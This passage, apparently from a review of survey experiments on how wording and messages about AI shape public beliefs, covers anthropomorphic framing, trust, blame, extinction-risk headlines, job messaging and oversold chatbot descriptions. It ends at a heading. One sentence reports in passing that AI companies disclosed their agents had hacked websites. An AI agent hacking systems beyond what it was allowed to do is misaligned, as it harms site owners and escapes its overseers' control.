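The evidence for these changes has two weaknesses. The researchers compared readers' answers only with their own earlier answers, without a comparison group that read something unrelated to AI. The questions about control and testing also differed before and after. On control, for example, an early statement was that AI systems can influence people's opinions, which is easier to accept than a later one, that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off.

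The other four groups answered the same questions, so they can partly substitute for the missing control group. The table shows how much each group's average changed on the five-point scales.

| Packet | Readers | AI is good for society | Testing can make AI safe | Humans may lose control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs, human terms | 175 | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| LLMs, plain terms | 162 | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
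| Recommendation systems, human terms | 191 | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain terms | 190 | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
| AI's dangers | 97 | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

The other groups became slightly more positive about society and testing, so taking the survey can't explain why readers of the danger packet became more negative. In the last column, fear of losing control seems to have fallen in every group, almost certainly because the later statements were harder to agree with. It fell least among readers of the danger packet, so the packet probably raised that fear too, but the before-and-after comparison hid the increase. The comparison between groups is imperfect, because a product announcement or a cheerful explainer may itself reassure people.

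After reading the danger packet, people also used more human terms when they described a chatbot conversation in their own words. They described a different conversation the second time, which may account for some of the rise. But if the packet caused the rise, people may say that AI "wants" or "decides" partly because they have come to believe that it could act against them. In that case, people's beliefs about AI would affect the language they use for it, as well as the other way around.

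### Machines, tools or companions

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, changed the message more and asked about LLMs' mental capacities instead of society. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or no video. The videos lasted less than five minutes and differed in only one section. They had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and explanation of how LLMs learn from data.

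The three videos drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that people can explain a complex system by its physical workings, by what it is designed for, or by treating it as something with beliefs and intentions. One video presented LLMs as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and covered the tasks they suit. The third presented them as companions with intentions of their own.

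Participants then rated how much LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. Companion viewers' ratings averaged 5.00 for cognitive capacities such as remembering things, compared with 4.47 in the other groups. Their ratings averaged 2.15 for emotional capacities, which included having intentions and being self-aware, compared with 1.62. Every group rated LLMs close to 1 on bodily capacities. The difference remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so the video also raised ratings of other capacities.

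It is hard to say whether the video made these viewers' beliefs more or less accurate. LLMs clearly do computations, which was one of the cognitive capacities, but there is no agreed test for whether LLMs have beliefs. The video shifted viewers' beliefs by about half a point, and a rating of 2.15 out of 7 is still low, so most viewers did not think that chatbots have feelings.

Companion viewers trusted LLMs' output less than tool viewers did (4.31 compared with 4.77), even though they saw more of a mind in LLMs. This is the opposite of what we would expect if human terms worked mainly by making AI seem cleverer and therefore more reliable. Watching any video left people more confident in their ratings of LLMs' capacities (4.95, compared with 4.47 for people who watched none), although the three videos described LLMs quite differently.

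### Did the videos change what people did?

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to 604 new people, and the companion video again raised ratings of LLMs' mental capacities. They also had the participants answer eight factual questions with help from a made-up LLM called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers so that half were wrong and half contradicted themselves. Some had both flaws, some had one and some had neither. One question was whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and a self-contradicting answer might first confirm that they can and then mention that diving is completely banned.

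The researchers measured reliance by how often a participant's answer matched Theta's. The match rate ranged from 74.4% for tool viewers to 76.6% for companion viewers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, so a participant who knew all the facts would have agreed with it half the time. Participants were unlikely to spot the wrong answers because the researchers chose questions outside common knowledge.

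Machine viewers were better at spotting contradictions. They agreed with 87% of the consistent answers and 57% of the self-contradicting ones, compared with 85% and 62% across all groups. In Lee and See's terms for trust in automation, their reliance had better resolution, because it varied more with the quality of each answer. This habit is probably useful with a real chatbot, but it would not necessarily have improved their scores in the experiment, where half of the self-contradicting answers reached the right conclusion.

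The effect of watching the machine video came from a single experiment with low stakes, and real chatbots contradict themselves much less often than Theta did. Still, it is the best evidence in this group of studies that telling people what AI is can affect how they use it. The companion video changed people's beliefs about minds more than the machine video did, but it had no detectable effect on their reliance.

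Using Theta also seems to have weakened the video's effect. Among companion viewers, those who answered the questions first rated LLMs' cognitive capacities at 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who gave their ratings first. The difference was similar among tool viewers.

How an AI is described can still affect what people think of it after they talk to it. For *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) recruited people at places such as community fairs, shops and a museum to chat for 15 minutes with "Jackie", a character on the companion app Replika. Beforehand, half read that Jackie computed its answers without mind or emotion, and half that Jackie thought about its answers and had a "deep mind and emotion". The second group was somewhat less sceptical that Jackie could be a caring, responsive companion, but no more inclined to think that it could inspire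 them or make them better people. On average, both groups doubted Jackie's promise as a companion, with ratings below the midpoint on both scales.

### Trust in products

Companies that describe a product in human terms usually want customers to trust it. *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such descriptions increase trust, using 954 participants, mostly from South Africa and the UK. Emily Bender, one of the researchers, co-wrote *The AI Con* and is a prominent critic of such language, so the team had no obvious reason to hope to find no effect.

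Participants read short pitches for eight pairs of invented products, such as two legal advisers or two drones. One pitch in each pair, chosen at random, used human terms and the other did not. There were four kinds of human terms: verbs of thinking ("knows"), verbs of independent action ("chooses"), verbs of talking ("tells") and biological metaphors ("neural"). Participants then answered one or both of two questions: which product they would trust more for their own use, and which would give its users better output.

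Across 4,985 choices about their own use, people picked the product described in human terms 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. The result for output was the same. However, people preferred human terms for recommendation systems and personal assistants, and in one round they preferred plain terms for drones. With this many comparisons some differences will appear by chance, but the preference for human-sounding personal assistants appeared in both rounds.

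Many participants explained their choices by what the product did. "I would trust AI more to transport goods than people," one wrote. Others said they had picked the lesser of two evils. The design was limited in that people who trusted neither product still had to choose one. Human terms gave a product little advantage over its rival in this experiment, but the result can't show whether years of such pitches have made people more trusting of AI products in general.

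A single word can describe AI in human terms. Some philosophers object to calling AI "trustworthy" because trust implies goodwill, which a machine lacks, and they prefer "reliable". Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, gave 478 people a definition of one word or the other. Participants then read three short stories about AI that helps a driver with planning, parking and steering. Both groups read the same stories, except for that word.

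The word "trustworthy" made no difference to how much people blamed the AI, how accountable they held it, how confident they felt about driving with it, or how much they accepted AI in cars overall. On two of eight more specific questions, people who had read the word gave higher ratings. They thought the technology would be easier to learn and agreed more that it "cares about our well-being".

The result for learning was barely significant and would not be after correcting for the eight questions asked. The result for well-being would still be significant, but the definition had told that group that trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms, so some people may have repeated what they had read. People in that group were no more likely to say they would use the technology.

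### Blame when AI makes a mistake

Describing AI in human terms might also affect whom people blame. Readers who are told that an AI "made an error" may forget about the company that built and sold it, and some companies have already argued that they are not responsible for what their AI produces. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, had 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people ended up in hospital and one died. One version described Dr. A.I. as an agent that "made an error when it recommended" the cure. The other described it as an instrument that a company had created and that generated the recommendation.

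The students rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients on a scale up to 100. The AI averaged 49.9 when it was described as an agent and 49.1 when it was described as an instrument. Differences appeared only when the researchers accounted for how much experience the students said they had with AI. Students with little experience blamed the AI more when it was described as an agent, and those with more experience did not. A plausible suggestion is that people who have no idea of their own about how AI works may adopt the one the sentence implies. Petersen and Almor cite similar findings on robots. Factory workers saw a robot as more human when a text said that "Paul" waited patiently during their lunch break, but technology students in a later study did not.

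The paper also concludes that students at every level of experience blamed the company less when the AI was the agent. The averages don't support this, because the company's average blame rating was 72.1 in that version and 69.3 in the other. The statistical model let the effect of wording vary with experience, which often means that the "main" effect describes only people at the bottom of the experience scale. The sample was also small, half the students rated their experience at 10 or less, and only the agent version mentioned an "error", so the two texts gave slightly different information.

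The packet experiment, with nearly seven times as many people, found moderate evidence that human terms do not affect how readers divide responsibility between the user, the developer and the AI. But its articles were about the technology in general. A sentence about who caused a death may affect blame more than eight pages of explanation. A larger version of the Dr. A.I. experiment would be a good way to test this.

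### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between the experiments disappears when they are sorted by how much they changed the information people received. The packets on LLMs gave the same facts in two wordings, and opinions hardly differed. The companion video presented a view of LLMs that the other videos left out, and the description of Jackie said outright that it had a mind. Both are content frames, as is the danger packet, which produced the largest changes. Replacing "reliable" with "trustworthy" falls in between, because "trustworthy" came with a definition that added a claim about caring. The pattern suggests that readers respond much more to what a text tells them about AI than to whether it uses human verbs.

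The experiments also measured different beliefs. Chen and colleagues asked about minds, while the questions used with the packets were mostly about society, jobs and safety. Someone can decide that a chatbot has intentions without changing their view of whether AI will replace teachers. None of these studies tested the same texts on both kinds of belief, so the effect on beliefs about minds and the lack of one on beliefs about society may both be real. One result suggests that wording alone has little effect on beliefs about minds too. After reading about LLMs, people who had seen the human terms were no more likely than the others to use such terms when describing a chatbot, with a Bayes factor of 18 in favour of no difference.

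All these researchers measured opinions within minutes of a single exposure, but people have been reading for decades that computers "learn" and "understand." Removing human verbs from eight pages may have little effect on someone who has been reading them for years. The packets kept the term "AI" in both versions, and "artificial intelligence" is itself a human comparison. Each exposure may also have an effect too small to detect, and these effects may add up.

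The little evidence on change over time doesn't show people steadily raising their ratings of AI's capacities. Two studies by Chen and colleagues asked people to rate LLMs on the same five cognitive and five emotional capacities, among others. Between November 2024 and August 2025, while chatbots improved and more people used them, the average rating on the five cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22. Ratings of the five emotional capacities barely changed. The two samples were different people, screened in slightly different ways, and nine months is short. A better test would follow the same people for a year or more while they read news that researchers had edited in one direction or the other.

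### The case for avoiding human terms

One objection critics raise to describing AI in human terms is that people will trust a system too much and rely on it when they shouldn't, which would be most dangerous in medicine or finance. The evidence mostly goes against this. Human terms did not raise trust in products overall, and the companion video raised neither trust nor reliance. The machine video did make people warier of answers that contradicted themselves, which gives critics some support. But that video also explained how LLMs work, and the explanation may have caused the effect.

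Critics also object that people who hear of one human ability will assume others. Someone who reads that a system "understands" X-rays may expect it to have a doctor's judgement as well. The companion video had a similar effect, raising viewers' ratings of mental capacities it had never mentioned. This is the strongest support for the critics in these experiments, but nobody checked whether viewers also expected the LLM to get more answers right.

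Critics also worry that human terms draw attention away from the companies that make the software. The evidence on how these terms affect blame is mixed and rests heavily on one small study. Critics' broadest worry is that such language feeds hype and distorts what governments do about AI. Those effects would develop across a whole society over many years, so an experiment in which people read something once can't settle the question. The press may also contribute less to the problem than critics suppose, at least on health, where Zhou and colleagues found that most sentences in every channel treated the AI as a thing.

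A careful writer may avoid "the model understands" because nobody has shown that it does, whether or not the phrase would mislead readers. Dorsch and Deroy add that choosing "reliable" over "trustworthy" seems to have no downside, since people who read "reliable" were just as confident about using the technology.

Plain terms can also mislead people, even when the writers consider them more accurate. When Inie and colleagues described one assistant as "powered by automatic pattern matching" instead of "powered by artificial intelligence", a participant wrote of trusting it with data "more than any AI". Another participant thought that a legal adviser would be more accurate because it did not use neural networks, but the researchers had only renamed them "weighted networks".

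## Experiments on messages about AI's risks and benefits

The packet about AI's dangers changed opinions far more than human verbs did, so a text's content seems to matter more than its vocabulary. Other researchers have tested content directly by giving some people reasons to fear AI and others reasons to welcome it, then comparing the two groups' answers.

### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

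Some critics think that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argued this in *Scientific American* in 2023, and a *Nature* editorial argued much the same. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people.

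The first experiment ran in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone or political slant.

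Participants then rated catastrophes, immediate harms and benefits. Depending on the study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed these ratings.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
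| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | under 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | under 0.005 | 0.051 |
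| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so about one test in 20 will look significant when there is no real effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they could expect three or four significant results even if no headline changed anyone's mind. Adjusted p-values are higher to allow for this. For example, the rise of 0.36 in the perceived likelihood of immediate harms is significant on its own (p = 0.03) but not after adjustment (p = 0.37).

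The clearest effect is a rise of about a quarter of a point, on the five-point scale, in AI's perceived capability to cause catastrophe. Only one result in the table supports the critics' claim that talk of catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. A better reason to doubt this result than its p-value is that the third study, which used the same question with more people, found a small change in the other direction. In the first study, the catastrophe headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause immediate harms, which is the opposite of what the critics claim.

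The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about biased software. Critics also worry that warnings about extinction take up newspaper space and legislators' time that could go to immediate harms. Comparing the catastrophe group with people who read nothing can't test this, because a participant can rate every danger higher at once, while an editor who runs a story on extinction has less room for one on biased hiring tools. Comparing the catastrophe group with the group that read about immediate harms would be a closer test, because editors have to choose between those stories, but it still wouldn't show how legislators spend their time.

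Respondents thought immediate harms were much more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they read. But they rated the two about equal in impact, which is strange because hardly any harm could be worse than the end of humanity. Perhaps they found it hard to take the catastrophe literally.

The results may also depend on the 2024 date. By then the public had heard about extinction from AI for a year or more, so five more headlines may have had less effect than the first ones did in 2023. AI companies had not yet disclosed that their agents had hacked websites, so today's readers might find a headline about losing control of AI easier to believe.

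### What the results mean for warnings as marketing

These experiments give some support to the suspicion that companies use warnings as advertising, since headlines about catastrophe made AI seem more powerful. One former tech executive, quoted in Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), calls the warnings "part fundraising".

However, being able to cause a catastrophe is different from being able to do useful tasks, such as filling in a tax return. A warning works as marketing only if it makes somebody buy, invest or defer to the company, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments didn't measure any of these. They also used news headlines rather than warnings from companies. Other experiments suggest that bad news about AI puts ordinary customers off it. Articles about AI's risks reduced support for developing it, and a text about its energy use made people less inclined to use it. Bender and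 Hanna have investors and politicians in mind, who may react differently.

### One sentence or a whole article

Message length probably has a large effect on how far opinions move. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested one-sentence messages in March 2020 on 1,936 US adults, the same group that began Brewer's panel study of media habits. Everyone read a definition of AI. One group then read that some people say AI can improve lives and solve many of the world's problems (the "social progress" message). A second group read that some say AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity" (the "Pandora's box" message). A third group read both messages, and a control group read neither.

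Support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the frightening one, 2.55 after both and 2.50 in the control group. The difference between the hopeful and frightening groups was statistically significant but small, at about a sixth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary). Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

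The researchers also showed some people pictures of Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, friendly household robots, or murderous machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. The pictures made no difference on their own, but they seemed to strengthen the effect of a sentence with the same mood. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the voice assistants with the hopeful sentence and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the film villains with the frightening one.

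Whole articles had larger effects. In an experiment published in Science Communication in 2025, researchers surveyed 3,165 US adults in May 2024. One group read a 426-word mock news article on AI's benefits for health, jobs, public safety and education. Another read a 405-word article on the same topics that focused on the risks, such as students no longer learning to write. A control group read only a definition of AI. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

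The hopeful article raised people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.40 points, and the worrying one lowered them by 0.80. Support for developing AI rose by 0.24 points after the hopeful article and fell by 0.67 after the worrying one. The paper reports the same two figures for the view that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. The worrying article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points and reduced trust in science to solve problems by 0.22. The hopeful article had no significant effect on either.

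The comparison with the control group is less reliable because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to skim. The control group therefore still included people who would have been removed from the other two. If careful readers think differently about AI, some of the gap has nothing to do with the articles. The comparison between the two articles doesn't have this problem, and it showed a gap in expectations of 1.2 points, much larger than any single sentence produced.

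The figures of 0.40 and 0.80 don't show that bad news is twice as powerful as good news, because nobody can write two articles of exactly equal strength. The researchers also can't say which arguments in either article produced its effect.

### Reading about AI or talking to it

People form opinions by using chatbots as well as by reading about them. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports one experiment on each, both run in Germany in August 2025.

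In the first, 862 people read a news article about a study in which a chatbot gave patients better answers than doctors did. One version stressed progress, and the other stressed uncertainty, harm and the question of who is accountable. The researchers also varied whether the article described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or as neither. The progress version raised trust in the AI by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale.

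That figure applies only to readers whose article said nothing about the chatbot's character. The paper's coefficients add up to a 0.03 rise in trust from the progress version when the chatbot was described as warm, and a 0.05 fall when it was described as precise. The effect is therefore fragile, since a few adjectives were enough to remove it. Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that a description of the chatbot reassured people who had read about risks and was redundant for people who had read about progress.

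In the second experiment, 868 people read a progress or a risk version of an article about AI and labour shortages, then used a chatbot to learn about brain–computer interfaces. This time the article had no reliable effect on trust in the chatbot (+0.11, margin of error −0.11 to +0.32). The risk version made people more afraid, and people who were more afraid trusted the chatbot slightly less, but this indirect effect was only about 0.05 points.

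The two experiments used different articles, so they don't establish that talking to an AI removes the effect of what people have read about it. In the first, people read about a medical chatbot and then judged that kind of system. In the second, they read about the labour market and then judged a chatbot that was explaining something else. An article about jobs may not be relevant to whether a chatbot understands brain implants.

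The experiments also give some idea of how carefully people answer online surveys. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who gave the same answer to every question in more than one block. That rule would have excluded about three-quarters of participants in each experiment, so they relaxed it to five blocks before looking at the results.

### Messages about jobs

Americans are more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs than about its other effects, but politicians had mostly not exploited this. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) examined the reasons in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Most participants read a statement by an invented politician about AI and automation, while a control group read none. The optimistic politician predicted new jobs and promised to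 promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and made both promises.

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The table shows how each statement changed these shares, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Gave job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
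|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no significant change |

People's views shifted toward the statement they read. The worried statement left them as ready to act as before, while the others made them less ready. None of the statements made people more willing to sign a petition. About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign one, but only about 3% did.

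The statements mostly swayed people who had held the opposite view. Optimists became more worried about jobs after reading the pessimistic or balanced statement, and pessimists became less worried after reading the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues conclude that talk about AI and jobs reduces polarisation, which may explain why parties that benefit from division had avoided the subject. This was two years before the arguments about slowing AI in autumn 2026, and Democrats and Republicans have since moved apart on it.

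Telling people that AI destroys jobs may also affect what they think of democracy. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, first analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI destroyed more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the researchers controlled for other differences.

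To test for cause, they showed 1,202 people in the UK and 1,200 in the United States one of two futures, in which AI either replaced human workers or created new jobs. People who saw workers replaced reported less trust in democracy and less willingness to engage politically with AI's development than people who saw jobs created. Some of the difference may have come from the hopeful future raising trust.

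This seems to conflict with Battiston and colleagues' result, in which the pessimistic statement did not make people less willing to sign a petition. The difference may be that their pessimistic politician promised to do something. Similarly, in the press release *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy*, carried by AlphaGalileo, Granulo proposes telling people that democratic choices can still shape AI's future. Neither experiment tested whether the promise explains the difference, though adding or removing it would be an easy test.

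Campaigners test messages to find out which ones get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested themes on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk had the least in every demographic group. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people think immediate harms are more likely, but the study measured only how persuasive the themes were. A message about children may work because the danger is large, or because parents are easily frightened. If campaigners choose their themes this way, the public will hear most about the risks that move people most, which may not be the biggest ones.

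### Arguments, counterarguments and answer boxes

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a series of informal polls that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2024. The polls collected probabilities, which can't be worked out from ratings of 1 to 5. About 570 Americans took part across four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. They estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read one of eleven short arguments, and gave a second estimate.

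In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, which is small compared with the starting average of 24%, and even with the median of 11%.

In the first round, by contrast, 21 of the 40 participants lowered their estimates and only seven raised them, often while calling the argument fairly compelling. The researchers had printed counterarguments under each argument, and when they removed these in later rounds, estimates tended to rise. This is only suggestive, because the first round was very small and the researchers did not randomly assign people to see counterarguments. It agrees with Amsalem and Zoizner's broader finding that frames have little effect when people see competing ones. Experiments with one-sided texts may therefore overstate the effect the same texts would have in a newspaper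 that also prints replies.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it was only about how AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the worst at raising people's estimates, yet people rated it the third most compelling. Ratings of how compelling a message is are therefore weak evidence of whether it changed anyone's mind, or even whether they followed it.

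The answer format also affected people's estimates. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider and some clicked a button for a range such as 5–25%. People who used buttons gave substantially lower estimates before they had read anything. Two of the buttons were for less than 1% and for 1–5%, which may have made low answers seem more acceptable. People with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same spot twice.

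Asking for odds can make a far bigger difference. The college graduates mentioned earlier gave a median estimate of 2% when asked for a percentage and 1 in 30 million when asked for "1 in X". No message in these experiments moved people nearly that far. The experiments are still useful because researchers can compare groups that answer in the same format. But a figure such as "the public thinks there is an 11% chance of catastrophe" depends partly on the format.

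### Does it matter who delivers the message?

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested whether 2,142 US adults would give more weight to a message about AI's environmental effects if it came from a scientist rather than a journalist. Some read that AI saves energy and helps to cut emissions, and others read that its energy use rivals that of whole countries. Half of each group were told the message came from a scientist, and half that it came from a journalist. A control group read neither message.

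The researchers then asked whether AI would affect the environment negatively or positively, on a scale from −100 to 100. The control group averaged 8.5. The good news raised the average by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 20.7 when it came from a journalist. The bad news lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4 points, respectively. The messenger made a significant difference to only one of the many things the researchers measured, people's preference for a fridge with AI. With so many comparisons, that could easily be chance.

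People who read the bad news also said they would use AI less. People who read the good news said they would use it no more than before, but they were more interested in smart thermostats and in paying for a chatbot subscription, even though the text was about energy-saving technology in buildings. Apparently they put chatbots and heating controls in one category, so a company can improve the image of one product by praising another that shares little with it except the label "AI".

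These results don't show whether people give a company's warning more or less weight than anyone else's. Scientists and journalists have some claim to be disinterested, whereas a company that calls its own product dangerous might seem unusually honest or boastful. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) contains data from an April 2026 experiment in which 635 Chinese adults read about AI from one of six sources: AI itself, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media or popular science personalities. Zhang measured their trust in AI before and after. A little over 100 people read each source, which is enough to detect a large difference between companies and scientists but probably not a small one. Chinese and American readers may also differ in how they regard governments and companies.

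### When a change of mind is an improvement

These experiments all show that messages can change people's beliefs about AI, but none shows that a message made those beliefs more accurate, because the researchers didn't know whether people at first overestimated or underestimated AI's risks and benefits.

In the experiment with the two mock articles, the hopeful one raised average expectations and the worrying one lowered them. If AI's future effect on health care has a correct place on the seven-point scale, at least one article must have moved the average further from it, but we don't know which. The worrying article did so if the correct place is above the control group's average, and the hopeful one did so if it is below.

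In AI Impacts' polls, the argument that experts gave substantial credence, such as 5%, to human extinction was the worst of eleven at raising people's estimates of that risk. But the median estimate was already 11%, and someone who drops from 20% to 10% after learning that experts say 5% has responded sensibly to the information. The argument failed to persuade, but it may have been the best for calibration if the experts are a good guide, which is disputed.

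Researchers could avoid much of this difficulty by asking about facts. Battiston and colleagues asked participants how LLMs work and offered three answers, and only 24% of the control group chose the right one (prediction). They asked this before showing the statements, to measure what people already knew. If they had asked again afterwards, they could have seen whether political talk about AI teaches people anything.

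Messages also affect how much people think they know. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, every version of the message lowered people's ratings of how well informed they were about AI and the environment, by between 3.7 and 5.3 points out of 100. Chen and colleagues' videos had the opposite effect, leaving viewers more confident. Brodeur and colleagues suspect that people had not previously considered AI's energy use and its energy savings together. If so, a one-sided text may have helped readers by showing them there was more to the subject than they had thought, even as it pushed their opinion to one side.

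### How long the effects last

Most of these researchers asked their questions within minutes of showing the message. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences between the groups in demand for intervention (p = 0.80) or in support for any policy. With roughly 750 people per group, the follow-up could have missed a lingering effect of two or three points, but most of the original 6.7-point rise had probably disappeared. A lot had happened in between, including Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government. Battiston and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that the effects of reminders and slogans fade faster than those of new information.

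An older experiment found a longer-lasting effect. In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander asked about 3,000 of his readers to read one of five online essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date, and he reported the findings in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016). Four essays were about AI risk, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation. Concern about AI risk rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale. A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained, and each group that read about AI risk was still significantly more concerned than the placebo group.

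One reader objected in the comments that people may have said they were more worried out of politeness to a writer they liked. That could explain some of the immediate rise, but most of the effect was still there a month later, when politeness should have worn off. A harder problem is that only about 2% of these readers had never heard of the debate about AI risk, and more than a third of those who took the first survey didn't take the second. People who finish a long essay by a favourite blogger, and come back a month later to discuss it, may remember its arguments better than most.

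The two follow-ups differ in almost every respect, so we can't tell from them whether the length of the text, the audience or the subject made the effect last. Both also tested only a single exposure. A newspaper reader in September 2026 saw a new warning every few days, and repeated warnings could keep opinion shifted for as long as they continue, even if the effect of each is small and fades within two months.

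## Experiments on how a product's description shapes users' judgement

Customers can test an advertisement's claims by using the product, whereas newspaper readers can't check a warning about extinction. Exaggerated advertising does less harm if customers quickly correct their expectations once they start using the product.

According to expectation-disconfirmation theory, which the marketing researcher Richard Oliver set out in 1980, people are pleased with a product if it does better than they expected and disappointed if it does worse. As they gain experience with it, their expectations should move closer to its real quality, and the effect of the original description should wear off.

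### Chatbots under the wrong name

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested how a product's description shapes users' judgement. Each of 162 US adults worked with one of six models, three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5) and three from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4). Participants first saw a landing page that gave a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, next to those of its siblings.

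For some participants, the page described a different model from the one they were about to use. Participants in the oversold group might read about GPT-5 and then work with GPT-3.5, while those in the undersold group might read about GPT-3.5 and then work with GPT-5. A matched group read about the model they used. Each group had 54 people.

Participants then did three tasks with the model, spending at least five minutes on each. They tried to reproduce a target picture by writing prompts, wrote a message applying for a job selling office furniture, and made up funny acronyms from sets of letters. They rated the model before the first task and after the last one, and after each task they said whether it had fallen short of, met or exceeded their expectations.

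The ratings before use differed as one would expect:

| Group | Perceived intelligence (1–7) | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 5.46 | 4.21 |
| Matched | 5.33 | 4.05 |
| Undersold | 4.79 | 3.96 |

The oversold group rated its model's intelligence 0.66 standard deviations higher than the undersold group did, a fairly large gap. Most of the gap came from underselling. The undersold group's rating was 0.54 points below the matched group's, while the oversold group's was only 0.13 points above it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.53). People may already expect so much from a famous company's chatbot that a flattering page can add little.

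The paper describes the first survey as coming before the landing page. If so, the page could not have affected the answers. The order is probably a mistake in the write-up, because a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

After the three tasks, undersold participants had raised their opinion of the model and oversold participants had lowered theirs. The matched group, which had read an honest description, also lowered its opinion slightly. The further the description was from the truth, the more people revised their opinion. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap between the groups narrowed but didn't close. They don't give the groups' average ratings after use or test whether the remaining gap was larger than chance would explain.

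Some of this narrowing would probably have happened without any descriptions. Nobody can undersell the weakest model in a family or oversell the strongest, so two-thirds of the oversold group used the weakest and two-thirds of the undersold group used the strongest. The undersold group's opinion may have risen partly because it had better models. If the oversold group did finish with the higher opinion, as the paper reports, that is more striking because most of its members had used a worse product.

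### Better work came from better models

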